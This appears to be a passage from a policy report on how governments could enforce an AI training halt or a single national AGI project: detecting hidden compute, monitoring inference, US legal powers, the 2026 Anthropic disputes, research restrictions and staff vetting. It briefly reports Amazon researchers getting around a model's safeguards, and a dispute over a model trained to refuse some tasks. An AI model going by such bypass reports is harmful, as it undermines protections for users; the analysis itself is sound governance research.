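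Network traffic is the most direct sign of a distributed run, because its sites have to exchange data. An investigator could look at how much data a group of chips sends and which internet addresses it contacts. Kryś and colleagues expect this to be difficult unless cloud providers share information. Barnett suggests that internet service providers could look for suspicious patterns, but concedes that capable adversaries might evade detection. Providers would also have to examine the traffic of many innocent customers to find a few suspects. Barnett also suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or reducing the permitted cluster size, which would spare internet users this scrutiny but burden more chip owners.

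Informants matter more as other signals weaken, but a small site has fewer employees who might report it. Paying or protecting informants would also make colleagues wary of one another, even those who had done nothing wrong.

Investigators would learn more from these signals by combining them. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* proposes pooling building permits, electricity and water use, job advertisements and satellite data, in a system modelled on checks against money laundering. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* similarly recommends satellite images as one check among several. Pooling the data makes a large site harder to hide, but it also gives officials detailed information about businesses that no one suspects.

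False alarms would be a serious problem when searching for small training runs. If investigators screened the power use of a million businesses and wrongly flagged only one in a thousand, they would have to investigate 1,000 innocent businesses, perhaps to find a handful of hidden clusters. Those businesses would have to open their premises or records because their electricity use resembled a data centre's.

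### Why a dangerous model extends monitoring to inference

Finding every forbidden training run would still not be enough if a dangerous model already existed. Barnett, who works at MIRI, examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. Chips could spread to places inspectors can't reach, or better algorithms could make limits on training useless. Public dependence on AI, company lobbying or hostility between states could also make controls politically impossible. He considers some setbacks reversible, such as a state's refusal to admit inspectors, but rates algorithmic progress and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

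His definition of a catastrophically dangerous model is broad. It includes any model that could directly cause a catastrophe, substantially help to develop another model that could, or be modified to do either. A model that only automates AI research might therefore qualify, even if it could not hurt anyone on its own.

Containing such a model is much harder than preventing it. Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte. Sixteen H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, hold 1.28 terabytes in total, so a cluster small enough to escape the MIRI rules could hold one of these models. Training also leaves many copies of the weights on different machines, and no one has found a reliable way to prove to another state that every copy has been deleted.

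Authorities would therefore have to monitor inference. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) add in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that controls on training would become less relevant at that point. Inspectors could look for prohibited uses, such as designing biological weapons or automating AI research, or check that chips run only approved models. Looking for prohibited uses is more intrusive because it may mean reading people's conversations with an AI system. Checking which model is running could in principle keep those conversations private, but people would need permission for the software on their own machines.

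Monitoring could be less intrusive with a classifier that MIRI describes, which recognises training from a chip's memory use and power consumption without reading the data on it. This would help an enforcer stop training without restricting inference. It would not distinguish the use of an approved model from the use of a stolen one, since both are inference.

A ban on dangerous models is meant to prevent this stage, but an exclusive AGI project would reach it deliberately. Once the project had a model that met Barnett's definition, he would want at least monitoring of the project's inference and continued surveillance to prevent theft of the weights. If the weights leaked anyway, the enforcer would have to extend monitoring to every cluster capable of running them. Outsiders would then lose privacy because of a security failure at an organisation they had been forbidden to compete with.

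Whoever obtained a stolen model that could automate AI research could use it to find more efficient training methods. These would lower the compute needed to train the next dangerous model, so the enforcer would have to police more small clusters.

### Whether acting early keeps surveillance small

Barnett argues that governments can preserve the option to restrain AI at relatively small cost if they act soon. He wants them to find existing stocks of chips, require location tracking on the next generation, and keep chipmaking equipment in few hands. He would also limit direct chip sales to small buyers, who would instead rent computing power from large data centres. Because nobody knows when control will become impossible, he recommends acting before there are clear signs of losing it.

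The argument is strong for hardware. Most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, so tracking it now would mainly affect companies. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip then went to a monitored site, investigators would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. A government that waited would have to search far more premises. Small buyers would still lose the right to own machines that most of them would have used harmlessly.

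Tracking chips does not stop algorithmic progress, however, so the limit would have to keep falling even if no one smuggled chips. Barnett accepts that holding AI back for more than a few months would probably require restrictions on research. Acting early would therefore spare many chip owners from surveillance but subject researchers to it.

The approach also assumes that compute is a good measure of danger, but there are several reasons to doubt this. Kryś and colleagues call it a rough proxy. Epoch AI thinks most of the measured efficiency gains may come from better data, including data generated by other models, and notes that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute. Models can also become more capable by running for longer on each task, which a limit on training compute would not cover. Barnett replies that running models long enough to be dangerous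 may need large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring.

Mueller, a critic cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), makes the most sweeping objection. He argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require total control of distributed computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best. The review does warn that large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade if distributed training keeps improving. But Mueller's objection seems too strong for the present. Distributed training lets the chips be spread across locations but doesn't change the number a run needs, and Kryś and colleagues expect companies with vast numbers of chips to stay ahead for the foreseeable future.

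Compute is therefore a good way to find the runs that could produce the next frontier model, but a much poorer guide to what a small cluster will be able to do in three years. Scher and colleagues suggest a low limit because of this uncertainty. A low limit is safer, but it subjects more harmless people to monitoring. That weakens the enforcer's normative legitimacy, because it is hard to justify searching someone's premises over a compute limit that may have little to do with the harm.

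Early action would also do less for a monopoly than for a general halt. Under a halt, no one is supposed to be improving the methods, so a limit set early could last. An exclusive project would keep improving them, and any leaked improvement would let outsiders do more with fewer chips. The enforcer could keep its surveillance small only if the project kept both its research and its weights secret.

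## Closing down or absorbing private AI companies

The offices, owners and main data centres of an exclusive project's largest domestic rivals are public knowledge, so the project could find them without chip records or satellite images. Its government would need legal authority to stop them, which in the United States Congress could grant fairly easily. A president acting alone has much less authority, although in 2026 the Trump administration twice restricted one company's business before any court had ruled on whether it had the power to do so.

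### What Congress could ban or license

Congress can regulate interstate commerce, which almost certainly includes training AI models for sale across the country. It could ban training runs above a set size, or require a licence for them and tell the licensing agency to approve only one project. Both would affect rivals in the same way, but licensing would let the government admit more developers later without a new ban or repeal.

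An agency almost certainly could not set up such a system by itself. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that agencies need clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance, which would surely include closing most of an industry.

Even with a clear statute, companies could raise constitutional objections. Some courts have treated computer code as protected speech, so a developer might argue that training a model is speech too. Courts would probably uphold a limit on FLOP, since it applies whatever the model is for, but they would probably strike down a law that singled out companies for their political views. The Constitution also bars Congress from punishing named people or companies without a trial.

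The owners' best claim may be for money. The Fifth Amendment would entitle them to payment for seized chips, but it often gives owners nothing when the government only restricts how they use their property. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), a brewery lost about three-quarters of its value when Kansas banned alcohol, and the Supreme Court held that the state owed the brewer nothing. Modern courts also consider how much the owner lost and what they could reasonably have expected, so an AI company might do better than the brewer. It would have an even stronger case if the government banned its work and then did the same work itself.

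The law is clearer on outright seizure. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court required compensation for the physical taking of personal property, in that case raisins. It had already held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property, which would help a company seeking compensation for seized model weights. Shutting down a company's frontier research would therefore probably cost the government much less than taking it over.

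### What a president could do alone

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the most obvious tool. It lets a president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence, and make companies put government orders ahead of other customers'. A president could use it to give a national project first claim on new chips. But to control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president would have to find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption. Those findings might be plausible for advanced AI chips.

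The Defense Production Act is better suited to ordering companies to do work than to ordering them to stop. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to require reports on training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The original Act also allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

Emergency economic powers are a worse fit. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president block dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest. The act exempts "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. A president could use it to cut off foreign customers or investors, but it would do little to stop an American-owned laboratory from training a model at home. Export controls have a similar gap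 because they cover what a company sends abroad or releases to foreigners, so a company could still train models for American users.

### The steel seizure case

The main limit on seizure by presidential order comes from a Korean War lawsuit. In April 1952, steelworkers were about to strike, and President Truman feared the army would run short of weapons. He ordered Charles Sawyer, his commerce secretary, to seize most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents kept running the mills for the government. Truman reported the seizure to Congress, which did nothing, and the companies sued.

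In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three, less than two months after the seizure. Justice Black wrote that the president's power had to come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and that neither authorised him to take the mills. Congress had considered allowing such seizures in labour disputes in 1947 and decided against it. The government returned the mills and the workers went on strike.

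Judges now rely mostly on Justice Jackson's concurring opinion. Jackson thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorised the action, uncertain when Congress had been silent, and weakest when the action conflicted with what Congress wanted. An order seizing OpenAI or Anthropic to create a monopoly would fall into one of the two weaker categories unless Congress authorised it first. Truman's lawyers cited the Korean War and still lost, so arguing that AGI is a greater emergency than a steel strike might not be enough.

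*Youngstown* does not protect companies from Congress, and it would support the president if Congress authorised a seizure and paid for the property. It is also a weaker defence against orders that fall short of seizure, because the government can claim it is only applying an existing law.

### The atomic energy monopoly

Congress has created a monopoly over a dangerous technology before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set up a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the wartime bomb project in January 1947. The Act imposed strict secrecy and gave the government ownership of all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) and nearly all the plants that could produce it. Private companies could not build such plants for themselves or patent inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons. Congress cancelled existing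 patents of that kind and promised their owners compensation.

It exempted research facilities too small to produce enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. The MIRI draft exempts clusters of up to 16 H100s for much the same reason. The nuclear exemption was easier to maintain because no one expected the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb to fall by two-thirds every year, as the compute needed for a given AI capability does.

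Private companies still did much of the work. General Electric ran the plutonium plant at Hanford and Union Carbide ran the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, both as contractors to the government, which owned the plants.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own reactors under licence and gave them more access to patents and technical information. By then the Soviet Union had the bomb, so the monopoly no longer kept the weapon from America's main rival. Britain and the Soviet Union were also developing nuclear power, and President Eisenhower wanted private investment and cooperation with allies. The government still owned the reactor fuel until 1964.

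The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 shows that Congress can keep private companies out of a whole field, but it is a much weaker precedent for closing companies that already exist. The government had paid for the nuclear industry and owned most of it, so Congress had few owners to dispossess. AI companies have private investors, paying customers and thousands of employees, all of whom would have reason to lobby against a takeover.

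### What the US government did in 2026

Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded permission for all lawful uses, and in February it threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to get it. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier can refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, so Anthropic could have argued that it didn't sell a version of Claude without those limits. No court had to decide the question, because the Pentagon turned to procurement law instead.

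On 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* describes the consequences. The Pentagon had 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems, and contractors could not use them in Pentagon work. The designation rested on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court:

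- **A defence procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252.** On 27 August a federal court in California set this designation aside, because the statute covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary and Anthropic was enforcing its contract in good faith. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking out.
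- **The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act.** On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld this designation by two votes to one. The majority held that Anthropic "manipulated" its product, within the meaning of the Act, by training Claude to refuse some tasks, and that the government did not have to show bad intent.

By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the appeals ruling, but the restrictions remained in force. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government could now use the Act against other American suppliers whose usage restrictions conflict with its operational needs. That would make companies more reluctant to refuse the government, but it would not let the government close them, since they could still train models and sell them to everyone else.

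On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and a less restricted version, Mythos 5, for selected cybersecurity partners. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

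The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China. The Harvard essay gives reasons to doubt that they can cover access to a model. The rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, but a Fable user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights or source code. The department had also earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The department might reply that users can extract a model's abilities by distillation. The letter also relied on a provision about military intelligence users in certain countries, but it applied to foreigners from every country.

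The facts were also in dispute. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including some from competitors, could find the same software flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but it also reports that government testers agreed its safeguards were extremely strong.

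The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were available again the next day. Anthropic had by then trained a new filter to block the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also promised government testers earlier access to future models and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Legion LegalTech, a customer, had sued to overturn the order but dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The order therefore ended without a ruling on whether it was lawful.

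A government can get its way with a weak legal case if its target cannot wait for a judge to rule. The steel companies got their mills back in eight weeks, which is quick for a court case. An AI company that went eight weeks without its best model would lose far more than eight weeks of sales, because customers would move to competitors and might not return. An official trying to favour one project could use temporary orders to weaken the others without formally closing them.

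The shutdown also cut off America's allies. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) argues that Washington barely considered them, and that such episodes strengthen the case for other democracies to build their own frontier AI. Imposing an American monopoly this way might create more foreign rivals to stop.

On 29 September, executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to internal checks and outside reviews of their models. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, the accord is voluntary and appears to have no legal force, so it gives no one grounds for a lawsuit.

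Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump described its job as coordinating federal policy and dealing with companies and the public. El Cronista found nothing that gave it a role in enforcing the accord. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* reports that it has 120 days to examine the government's role in AI, so its report would be due around the start of February 2027. Clayton has said the group will look at existing law and at what Congress could do, but Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation.

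### Ban, merger, purchase, public shares or contracts

None of these actions transferred ownership of an AI company or stopped one from training models. A government that wanted to end private frontier development could do it in several ways, and the owners would lose much more under some than under others.

| Method | What the government would need | Effect on private frontier work | What owners would lose |
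|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | A statute | Ends it wherever the law applies | The business, perhaps without compensation |
| Merger | The owners' agreement and relief from competition law | Ends it if every rival joins | Independence, though they may keep shares |
| Purchase | Money and willing sellers, or a statute to force a sale | Ends it at the companies bought | Control, in return for payment |
| Public shares | An agreement or a statute | A small stake changes little; a majority could stop the work | Part of the profits, and possibly control |
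| Contracts | A budget and willing companies | Continues, partly for the government | Some freedom to choose their work |

Only a ban covers companies that do not exist yet. If the government bought every leading laboratory, their founders could take the money and start new ones unless the law or the terms of sale prevented it. The government also could not force employees to stay, because the Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude. If a takeover drove away the best researchers, the government would have the laboratories' existing models but much less ability to improve them.

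A merger is the least coercive way to create a single project, if the companies really want to merge. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to AGI first. But a merger of all the leading developers would normally break competition law. Congress could grant an exemption, and the Defense Production Act already protects some voluntary agreements between companies from antitrust claims. If the alternative to merging were a ban, the companies' agreement would be only formally voluntary.

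Public ownership of shares in AI companies has received the most political attention. In early June, Trump said that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) reports that he named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested a 5 per cent stake. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of each large AI company.

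A 5 per cent stake would let the public share the profits without giving the government control over research. If the government held more than half the votes in every company, it could tell all but one to stop frontier work, though the remaining shareholders would probably sue for the loss of their investment. A "golden share", which carries a veto over certain decisions, would be a cheaper way to get that control. The government obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025 as a condition of the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim mentions proposals for golden shares that would let governments intervene when AI threatens public safety. A veto over large training runs would let the government stop a company's frontier work while leaving its other business in private hands.

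### The argument over public control

Supporters of nationalisation object to leaving such a powerful technology to a few unelected executives. Ackerman compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Some executives sympathise with the idea. Futurism quotes Altman as saying in March that "it might be better if building AGI" were a government project, although he thought this unlikely on the current path. Kim points to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the public power company that Congress created after turning down Henry Ford's bid for a government dam and factories. Private power companies continued to operate elsewhere, so the TVA is a good precedent for public ownership of infrastructure but not for a monopoly.

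In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that officials would decide which companies and technical approaches deserved support, and that this would hold back innovation and threaten free speech. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation. Supporters of an exclusive project could answer that slowing innovation is one of their aims. The objection about speech is harder for them to answer, because a government that owned the only advanced AI system could influence what millions of people read and which questions they could get answered.

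In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) argues that nationalisation has already begun through subsidies, procurement, export controls and public stakes, and that a limited stake could make AI companies more acceptable to the public (in this report's terms, give them more sociological legitimacy). He also warns that a state with money in a company may be slower to investigate it. He proposes putting the shares in a separate public fund with little or no voting power, and leaving regulation to independent agencies and courts. This would work for sharing profits, but an exclusive project needs the government to control who may train models, which is the power Kalash wants to keep away from the shareholder.

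Both supporters and opponents of public control can cite the Pentagon dispute. Supporters can say that a private company should not decide what an elected government's armed forces may lawfully do. Opponents can point out that Anthropic was able to refuse to take part in mass surveillance because it was a separate company with other customers. Under a state monopoly, the government would be both developer and customer, and employees who objected could resign but would have no rival laboratory to join.

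## Restricting AI research and publication

If the enforcer closed a rival laboratory, its researchers could still take their ideas to a university or another country. The enforcer would also have to lower its compute limit each time someone found a better training method. To avoid that, it would have to stop outsiders from discovering, publishing or teaching such methods.

### Why chip limits do not stop research

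Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a limit on chips would slow them somewhat. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the computing power used for each original paper. About half of the innovations would have been possible with eight H100s, and the MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to 16 unmonitored. The transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, came from experiments on one machine less than a tenth as fast as a single H100.

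These figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. The amount of hardware used to develop a typical innovation has also been doubling about every year, and could reach 1,000 H100s by 2028. Gundlach and colleagues add that the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data may account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. Both innovations help large training runs more than small ones, so someone with a few chips might invent an important method without being able to tell how much it would help at the frontier.

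That person could still publish the idea for a better-equipped laboratory to test. Scher and colleagues worry most about sudden jumps in efficiency. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Another such jump could make a compute limit obsolete before inspectors had time to lower it.

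### What the MIRI draft would ban

Article VIII of the draft would restrict research on better ways of training general-purpose AI, methods for distributed training, and advances in the design or manufacture of AI chips. It includes chip design partly because a data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity and is easier to hide. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal.

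A Research Controls division within the treaty's technical body, with a representative from each member state, would sort restricted research into two classes. Researchers could continue "controlled" work under monitoring but would have to stop "banned" work, which states could not fund, host, teach or publish. The division could also change the categories, so a project that was legal when it began might have to stop before it was finished. Scher and colleagues want the division to be able to add other approaches, such as brain-inspired AI, if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

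Under a monopoly, the exclusive project would continue the research that was banned for everyone else. Officials who decided what outsiders could study would also decide how much competition the project faced.

### Interviews, employment checks and auditors

Article IX tells each state to set up an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explains the rules to them and punishes violations. The agency would also give people a secure way to report restricted discoveries made by accident. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics or were working close to them, possibly with someone from the researcher's own government present. The authorities would monitor where these researchers worked and place American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations, including former AI developers.

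How intrusive this becomes depends on how many people the authorities decide to watch. Scher and colleagues give rough estimates for several groups:

| Group | Estimated number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | Common belief in the field |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | About 5,000 | 2,708 contributors named in six model announcements and papers, rounded up for missing companies |
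| Attendees at top AI conferences | About 70,000 | Attendance estimates |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million | Company headcounts, mostly not researchers |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | Users of online courses and software platforms |

Interviewing the first three groups would take few officials. If each official saw 100 people a year, 50 could cover the company staff and 700 the conference attendees. The burden would fall mainly on the researchers, who would have to account for their work to foreign officials every year because of what they know.

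Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, goes further and lists 28 possible measures. High-risk organisations might have to register research plans in advance, submit results before publication, let an AI system screen their code, and accept monitoring software on their staff's work devices. Investigators could also run sting operations, in which an undercover agent offers someone a job on a forbidden project, and use lie detectors, though scientists have not established that these are reliable for screening. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best means of finding secret projects, and automated checks to work best on organisations that have declared themselves. He warns that without safeguards some of these measures could be used for political repression.

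A ban might deter much of the research even without surveillance, since most researchers want legal jobs and investors avoid illegal businesses. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut effort on frontier research to 1–10 per cent of its previous level, but calls this speculative. If the number of people fell in proportion, 50 to 500 of the 5,000 company staff would carry on, perhaps as many as the field now considers critical. They would achieve much less in hiding and without large clusters, unless a government sheltered them and supplied the clusters.

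Governments could also pay researchers to do other work. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 helped keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work. An exclusive project could hire some of the people it displaced, an option that would not exist under a general halt. The same paper also suggests that states might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. A monopoly would find that hard to justify while paying its own staff to do similar work.

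All these measures are designed for research done by people. AI companies are trying to automate that research, and interviewing researchers reveals little about experiments designed by software. Scher notes that copies of an AI system are much easier to hide than human experts, although monitoring the copies raises fewer legal and moral objections. If models could do most AI research themselves, the enforcer would have to monitor inference as well.

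### Nuclear secrecy and the Progressive case

Physicists began keeping nuclear research secret before any government required it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recounts how Leo Szilard and other scientists withheld papers that could have helped Nazi Germany build a bomb. One paper showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists had concluded from a faulty measurement that it would not, so they relied on heavy water and never obtained enough of it. Secrecy worked well in this case because few people knew the result and they agreed on why it mattered.

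The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made such secrecy compulsory. It created a category called Restricted Data, which covers information about making atomic weapons or producing their fuel unless the government releases it. This information is "born secret", even if a private citizen works it out from public sources. *'Born Classified'* (Goodale, 1979) explains that the government only has to show that the information fits the definition and that the publisher had the knowledge the Act requires, such as reason to believe that it would help a foreign nation. The government need not show that anyone had classified or leaked the information.

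The main test came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had used only unclassified sources. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren blocked the technical parts. He accepted that "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", but thought the article could help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He also reasoned that wrongly allowing publication could lead to nuclear annihilation, whereas a later court could correct a wrongful ban.

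*United States v. Progressive Inc*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University, describes how the secret soon came out despite the injunction. Physicists at a government laboratory wrote to a senator, listing published sources that revealed the design. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Another newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a private citizen, that also disclosed the secret. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November, eight months after the first court order. Higher courts never decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

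Only a few more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since then, and there are no widely publicised reports of a non-state group having one. Secrecy probably explains only part of this, because a bomb also requires scarce material and a large industry. Chips play a similar role for AI, but a paper on a better training method can reduce the number of chips needed, while Morland's article did not reduce the amount of plutonium a bomb needs.

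### Patent secrecy and encryption

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets US agencies stop an inventor from patenting, publishing or even using an invention that affects national security. Scher and colleagues count hundreds of such orders on cryptography over the decades. But the system covers only people who apply for a patent, and AI researchers often post their work online. The orders can also be hard to defend in public. In 1978 the government imposed one on George Davida, a Wisconsin computer scientist who had invented an encryption device, and withdrew it within months, after he and his university protested.

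Export controls on encryption are the closest precedent for controlling software. Until 1996 the State Department treated encryption as a munition, and exporters needed a licence. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program called Snuffle as an academic project, sued because the rules prevented him from publishing it or discussing it freely at conferences. A federal court in California ruled in 1996 that his source code was speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the full court set that opinion aside for a rehearing. The government relaxed the rules in 2000 before the rehearing, so the case left no binding precedent.

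By then the controls were failing anyway. Phil Zimmermann's free encryption program PGP had spread around the world after its release in 1991, and foreign companies were selling strong encryption that American companies could not freely export. The controls had delayed the spread of encryption at a growing cost to American business, but they could not stop people abroad from writing their own encryption software.

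### Published methods and downloaded models

Machine learning in 2026 resembles encryption in the 1990s more than nuclear physics in 1940, because developers have already published many of their methods. Barnett relied on these publications to compile his catalogue. Thousands of people have read them, so a ban could only slow further discoveries. Leading companies' unpublished methods would be easier to protect, but Scher notes that they are often small pieces of knowledge, which are hard to secure. An engineer could explain some of them in a conversation.

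Researchers also live in many countries, so an American ban would leave Chinese laboratories free to continue. Barnett doubts that US chip controls will slow those laboratories' work on better algorithms, because they probably already have enough hardware for it. Five of the 17 innovations he catalogued for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek, although that count may be too high because companies tend to cite their own work. Even a worldwide treaty would have gaps. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett warns that researchers could move to states that refuse to cooperate, and that governments might not let inspectors into classified programmes.

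An open-weight release gives outsiders a finished model, not just a method. If the model were good at AI research, they could use it to partly replace the experts whom the enforcer was watching. The enforcer could require permission before anyone published the weights of a model above a certain capability, but the rule would be useful only before the first release. Barnett thinks that if a developer had shared the weights with a small group, the authorities might be able to stop the weights from spreading further, but would struggle to prove that they had.

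American courts might accept limits on releasing model weights more readily than limits on publishing papers. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which people write and discuss, but not weights, which only a machine can use. They expect a licensing system for model releases to survive in court if it has proper safeguards. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), the summary page for their project, calls the analysis a starting point outside the expertise of the MIRI team that supervised it. If Mark and Scher are right, the government could stop a company from releasing a model more easily than it could stop a professor from explaining how to train one. The explanation might do the monopoly more lasting damage, since others could use it to train better models.

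### Whether a narrow ban is possible

In American law, forbidding someone to publish is a prior restraint. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a scheme for classifying AI research as a classic case of it. Courts presume such restraints unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Most AI papers would not meet this test, though Warren thought the hydrogen bomb article did. A method that makes training 5 per cent cheaper poses no immediate threat, but 50 such methods together would cut the cost by more than 90 per cent. The enforcer would want to suppress all 50, but a court might not find any one of them dangerous enough to justify a restraint.

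Supporters of restrictions can borrow Warren's argument that censorship, unlike mass death, can be reversed. The argument is serious, but it could justify suppressing almost anything if officials described a large enough catastrophe. Officials may also keep their evidence secret. When *The Progressive* asked Warren to lift his injunction, the government classified his response and did not let the defendants read it. Under a monopoly, censorship might not be reversible, because the project might gain enough power to keep the restrictions in place.

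Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research and accept that it is normally a bad idea. They argue that only a narrow field needs to close, with negligible harm outside AI, though they concede that the ban might have to be fairly broad within it. The field's history suggests that even this would be difficult. The transformer came from work on machine translation. So did byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting text into pieces, which also appears in Barnett's catalogue. Translation looks like the kind of specific application that the MIRI draft would allow. An official who wanted to stop the transformer in 2017 would have had to foresee its other uses or restrict translation research in general. Scher acknowledges that the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict.

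A narrow ban would be easier to maintain if scientists supported it. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. Like Szilard's colleagues, they had reason to believe that restraint served everyone. AI researchers might accept a general halt on similar grounds. They would have less reason to accept a monopoly, because they would have to give up their work so that one organisation could continue it.

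## Vetting and watching the project's own staff

Restrictions on outside researchers would achieve little if the project's own employees leaked its secrets to them. An employee could carry the weights out on a memory card the size of a fingernail, which can hold a terabyte, about the size of the leading open models. An experienced engineer could also share the methods from memory. A rival government with plenty of chips might save months or years of research by recruiting one well-informed defector.

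Technical controls can do much to protect a model's weights from theft. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft set of rules for protecting AI laboratories against the most capable states. The rules would keep the weights in isolated enclaves whose outgoing connections are physically too slow to carry them out. At one megabit a second, for example, a terabyte would take 93 days. Two people would have to authorise critical operations on a protected model, and nobody could work alone in the most sensitive rooms. But none of this would stop staff from revealing what they know, so the project would also have to decide whom to trust.

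### The steps of a security clearance

Governments have long experience of making that decision. In the United States, a clearance for the most sensitive work involves five steps:

1. **Background investigation.** The applicant fills in a long questionnaire about past homes, jobs, relatives, debts, drug use and foreign contacts. Investigators check the answers against records and interview the applicant and people who know them. Officials then judge the results against 13 published guidelines.
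2. **Compartments.** A clearance only makes someone eligible to see secrets. They also have to need a particular secret for their work, and a manager admits them to one compartment at a time.
3. **Continuous monitoring.** Automated checks look for arrests, debts and other warning signs, while the employer logs what its staff open and copy.
4. **Reporting.** Employees have to report foreign travel and close or continuing contacts with foreigners, often before they travel.
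5. **Limits after leaving.** The duty of secrecy lasts for life, and some former employees must let the government review anything they want to publish. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had not submitted, although the government did not claim that it revealed classified information.

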